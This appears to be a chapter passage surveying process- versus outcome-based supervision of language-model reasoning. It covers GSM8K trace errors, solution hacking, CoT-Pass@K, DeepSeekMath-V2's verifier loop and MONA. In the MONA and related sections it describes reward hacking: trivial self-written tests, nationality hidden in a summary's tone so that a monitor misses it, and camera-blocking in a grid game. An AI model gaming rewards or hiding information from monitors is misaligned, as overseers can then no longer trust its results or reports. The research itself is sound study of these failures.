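Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind published the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and measured both the share of wrong final answers and the trace error rate, which is the share of right answers whose reasoning contained at least one wrong step. For the trace error rate, people checked the reasoning behind each model's right answers to 200 problems.

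In the most outcome-based method, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those with the right answer, regardless of their steps. The only worked solutions it was given were five examples in its prompt. In the most process-based method, the model imitated human-written solutions. Other versions trained on the solutions or steps that a reward model rated highest. At test time, a majority vote or a reward model chose among 96 answers.

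| Training | Chooser at test time | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Solutions the ORM rated highest | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then the ORM's choices | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
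| Human solutions, then the PRM's choices | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers was almost as good as imitation at producing right answers, but the reasoning behind those answers contained many more faulty steps. The trace error rates are noisy. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if only errors marked by both raters counted, and 31.7% if errors marked by either rater counted. Some of the errors are also mild. In one solution, the model correctly worked out that a man uses six face masks a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and doubled six to get the right total for two days.

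Surprisingly, a learned outcome reward model (ORM) led to sounder reasoning than a perfect check of the answer. The trace error rate was 5.5% when the language model trained on the solutions the ORM scored highest, compared with 12.4% when it trained on all solutions with correct answers. The ORM was trained only on whether final answers were correct, yet its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with its own outcome labels 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step was easier for the ORM than working out the answer. The language model also had little chance to exploit the ORM, because the team retrained the ORM in every round and used at most five rounds of selection rather than thousands of reinforcement learning updates.

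Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics is a favourable case for outcome rewards, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured result. For example, an assistant might raise its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

### Shortcuts on hard problems

The harder the problem, the stronger the incentive to bypass the reasoning. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied what they call solution hacking, in which a model reaches the right answer but replaces an essential part of the derivation with guessing, search or recall. One problem was to find the longest round trip through 1,038 evenly spaced points on a circle. The model stated a formula as known, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted 1,038, without any argument that it holds in general.

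The definition also covers some logically sound methods. In another problem, the task was to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby odd numbers until it found primes with the right product. Every whole number has only one prime factorization, so the matching product proves that the answer is correct. Ren and colleagues still count this as a shortcut, because it avoids the number theory the problem was meant to test.

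PhD-level experts labeled 300 solutions, and their labels were used to tune a panel of three language models that detected shortcuts by majority vote. The panel was given the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and no model judged its own work. The panel's verdicts matched the experts' 75.4% of the time.

The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition-level problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. The table covers six of the eleven models tested on the two harder groups. The newest GPT and Claude models among them now have successors.

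| Model | Right answers | Share of right answers flagged | Right and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The panel's shortcut rates are better read as estimates than as minimums. Ren and colleagues call them lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had found and wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean solutions. But with those error rates, the panel would overcount whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions contained shortcuts. Undercounting is still plausible, since a statistical correction to an earlier detector raised the estimates for three models in every subject.

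A step checker would not reliably identify solutions that use shortcuts. Ren and colleagues ran one on 226 correct solutions, and it flagged 85% of those that used shortcuts but also 53% of those that didn't. A numerical search can reach the answer without a wrong step, and a real derivation may contain a harmless slip.

Ren and colleagues suggest that outcome-based training causes the shortcuts, since guessing and checking earns more reward on average than giving up, but they present this as a conjecture and did not train any models to test it. Their data give it mixed support. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, had the highest shortcut rate. Successive versions of GPT and Gemini took fewer shortcuts, while Claude's rate fell over three versions and then rose from 20.4% to 35.2% with Opus 4.8. Without knowing how each model was trained, nobody can attribute these changes to one kind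 of reward.

### The case that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome rewards improve reasoning even though they never check it. Suppose a policy reasons soundly with probability $p$, and that sound reasoning reaches the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and flawed reasoning with probability $\beta$. If $\alpha > \beta$, then in large groups the average GRPO advantages are

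$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{flawed}] = -\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$, sound solutions average +0.97 and flawed ones −0.24, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

The averages don't show that 57% of the right answers in this example come from flawed reasoning, and that each gets the same advantage, +1.18, as a right answer with sound reasoning. A shortcut that worked 80% of the time would also become more common at first, because the policy's overall success rate is only 42%. Sound reasoning can displace that shortcut later only if it succeeds more often, and it has no advantage over a shortcut that always works. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce flawed reasoning when their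 assumption fails.

Their experiments address a puzzle about pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts is right. Reinforcement learning usually raises pass@1, but with many attempts the original model often catches up. Some researchers have concluded that training only makes the model's existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the original model's successes were luck, so they introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If $D$ of $G$ sampled solutions meet both conditions,

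$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

For example, if four of 16 solutions have the right answer but only one of those has sound reasoning, pass@4 is 73% and CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on outcome rewards. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning in each solution several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model kept a clear lead up to 1,024 attempts on CoT-Pass@K, which requires at least one of K attempts to have both sound reasoning and a correct answer. The benefit was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, where the original model also found sound solutions within a few attempts. Training did not improve results on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

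The measure depends on the judge's accuracy. Wrongly accepting a solution matters more as $K$ grows, because one accepted solution is enough to count as a success. The definition also requires reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so the judge may reject a sound solution that leaves out steps. This could favour the trained model if the original model writes tersely. Wen and colleagues combined the repeated verdicts under lenient and strict rules and checked some difficult cases by hand, which reduces these risks but does not remove them. The judge avoids one risk of using a PRM as a reward, since no policy was trained to exploit the judge.

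They also repeated the training run and tracked what share of the right answers came from sound reasoning. This share rose from the start, as the theorem predicts. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses whose answers are all right, so it can't correct those flaws. Outcome rewards thus seem to improve reasoning only as long as its flaws still cause wrong answers.

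### DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards whole proofs

When a formal proof such as AlphaProof's is accepted, its reasoning is sound because a program has checked every step. Proofs in ordinary language have no such checker, and often no final number to compare with a known answer. DeepSeek had used fixed rules to train R1-Zero, so for these proofs it switched to a learned grader. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a training loop with three roles.

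The first role is the verifier, which reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of them. If the mathematicians' score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the verifier's reward is $1 - |s' - s|$.

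This reward gives a verifier full credit for scoring a bad proof correctly, even if the verifier invented the faults it reports. To prevent this, DeepSeek trained a meta-verifier on mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's criticisms. The meta-verifier judges whether the faults exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward is multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing a fault can reduce the reward to zero. The average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring accuracy. This improvement is less impressive than it looks because the meta-verifier that produced these ratings was also used to set the reward.

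The third role is the generator, which writes a proof and then assesses it. If the verifier scores the proof $s$, the generator scores itself $s'$, and $q$ is the rated quality of its self-assessment, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,q$$

provided that the response has the required format.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | Highest possible reward |
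|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator therefore earns a higher reward for admitting a fault in its proof than for denying it, and a still higher one for fixing it. But it also earns the full reward if its proof contains a fault that the verifier misses.

To keep up with the generator, DeepSeek retrained the verifier on new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof received a score of 1. DeepSeek sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

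Repeating the analysis helps only if the verifier sometimes notices the fault. If one analysis catches it 30% of the time, eight independent analyses all miss it only 6% of the time. If the verifier always misses the fault, the process labels the proof 1, which trains the next verifier to accept it too. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels were consistent with expert judgement when checked, but they give no figures.

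Unlike a step-by-step PRM, this method gives each proof a single score, so DeepSeek didn't have to define a step, and the generator can't collect extra reward by adding steps. The verifier also reads the whole proof, so an opening sentence on its own should score 0. But a single score doesn't help with credit assignment. The method also has the overhead that DeepSeek complained about with PRMs, since a large model must read every proof and needs regular retraining.

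Human experts graded the final results, so errors in the verifier could not inflate them. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. It achieved these results with a large search at test time, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof. Shao and colleagues do not report a run in which the generator trained without meta-verification, so that safeguard's contribution is unknown.

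### The safety case for supervising the process

Some researchers wanted to supervise reasoning for safety as well as accuracy. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organization Ought, made an early case for doing so. It contrasted systems built from steps that people understand and supervise directly with systems optimized end to end for results. Process supervision can work on tasks such as long-range forecasting, where the outcome arrives too late to learn from. It also gives a system no reward for gaming a measure of outcomes, which a very capable system might do by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that developers would feel constant pressure to abandon the approach, because end-to-end training can almost always improve any single metric.

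*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method based on this idea. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with its own reward and all later ones. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits a step only with its own reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. The policy is then not rewarded for setting up a later exploit unless the overseer approves of the step that does so.

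In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on better tests it had not seen. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better code. In another experiment, the model had to summarize a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the summary. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Ordinary training, unlike MONA, taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, which a monitor did not detect.

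Both methods received the same rewards at each step, so step rewards alone did not prevent the hacking. The hacking also returned under MONA when the approval came from letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring the result. Math-Shepherd labels steps in much the same way, and Farquhar and colleagues rule out that kind of feedback because it depends on outcomes. A PRM trained on rollouts therefore scores individual steps, but its labels still reward whatever leads to the right result.

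Under MONA, a policy can't learn a good strategy if the overseer fails to see its value, and Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems. Its performance also depends on the quality of the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines a simple grid game in which a program can block a camera to score twice. In the original experiment's data, the program used this hack in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after MONA with perfect approval. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned model. The best version never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It had trained for about 1,500 steps instead of roughly a million, so it may not have learned enough to hack.

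The main objection to the safety case is that it depends on a trustworthy judge of each step. MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, and the policies that earned high PRM scores with "Thank you." or one opening sentence needed only one step. Training against such a scorer rewards whatever scores well, even when it isn't good reasoning, which is no safer than rewarding whatever produces the right answer. Rewarding reasoning for how it looks can also make it less informative to people who read it to find out what a model is doing.
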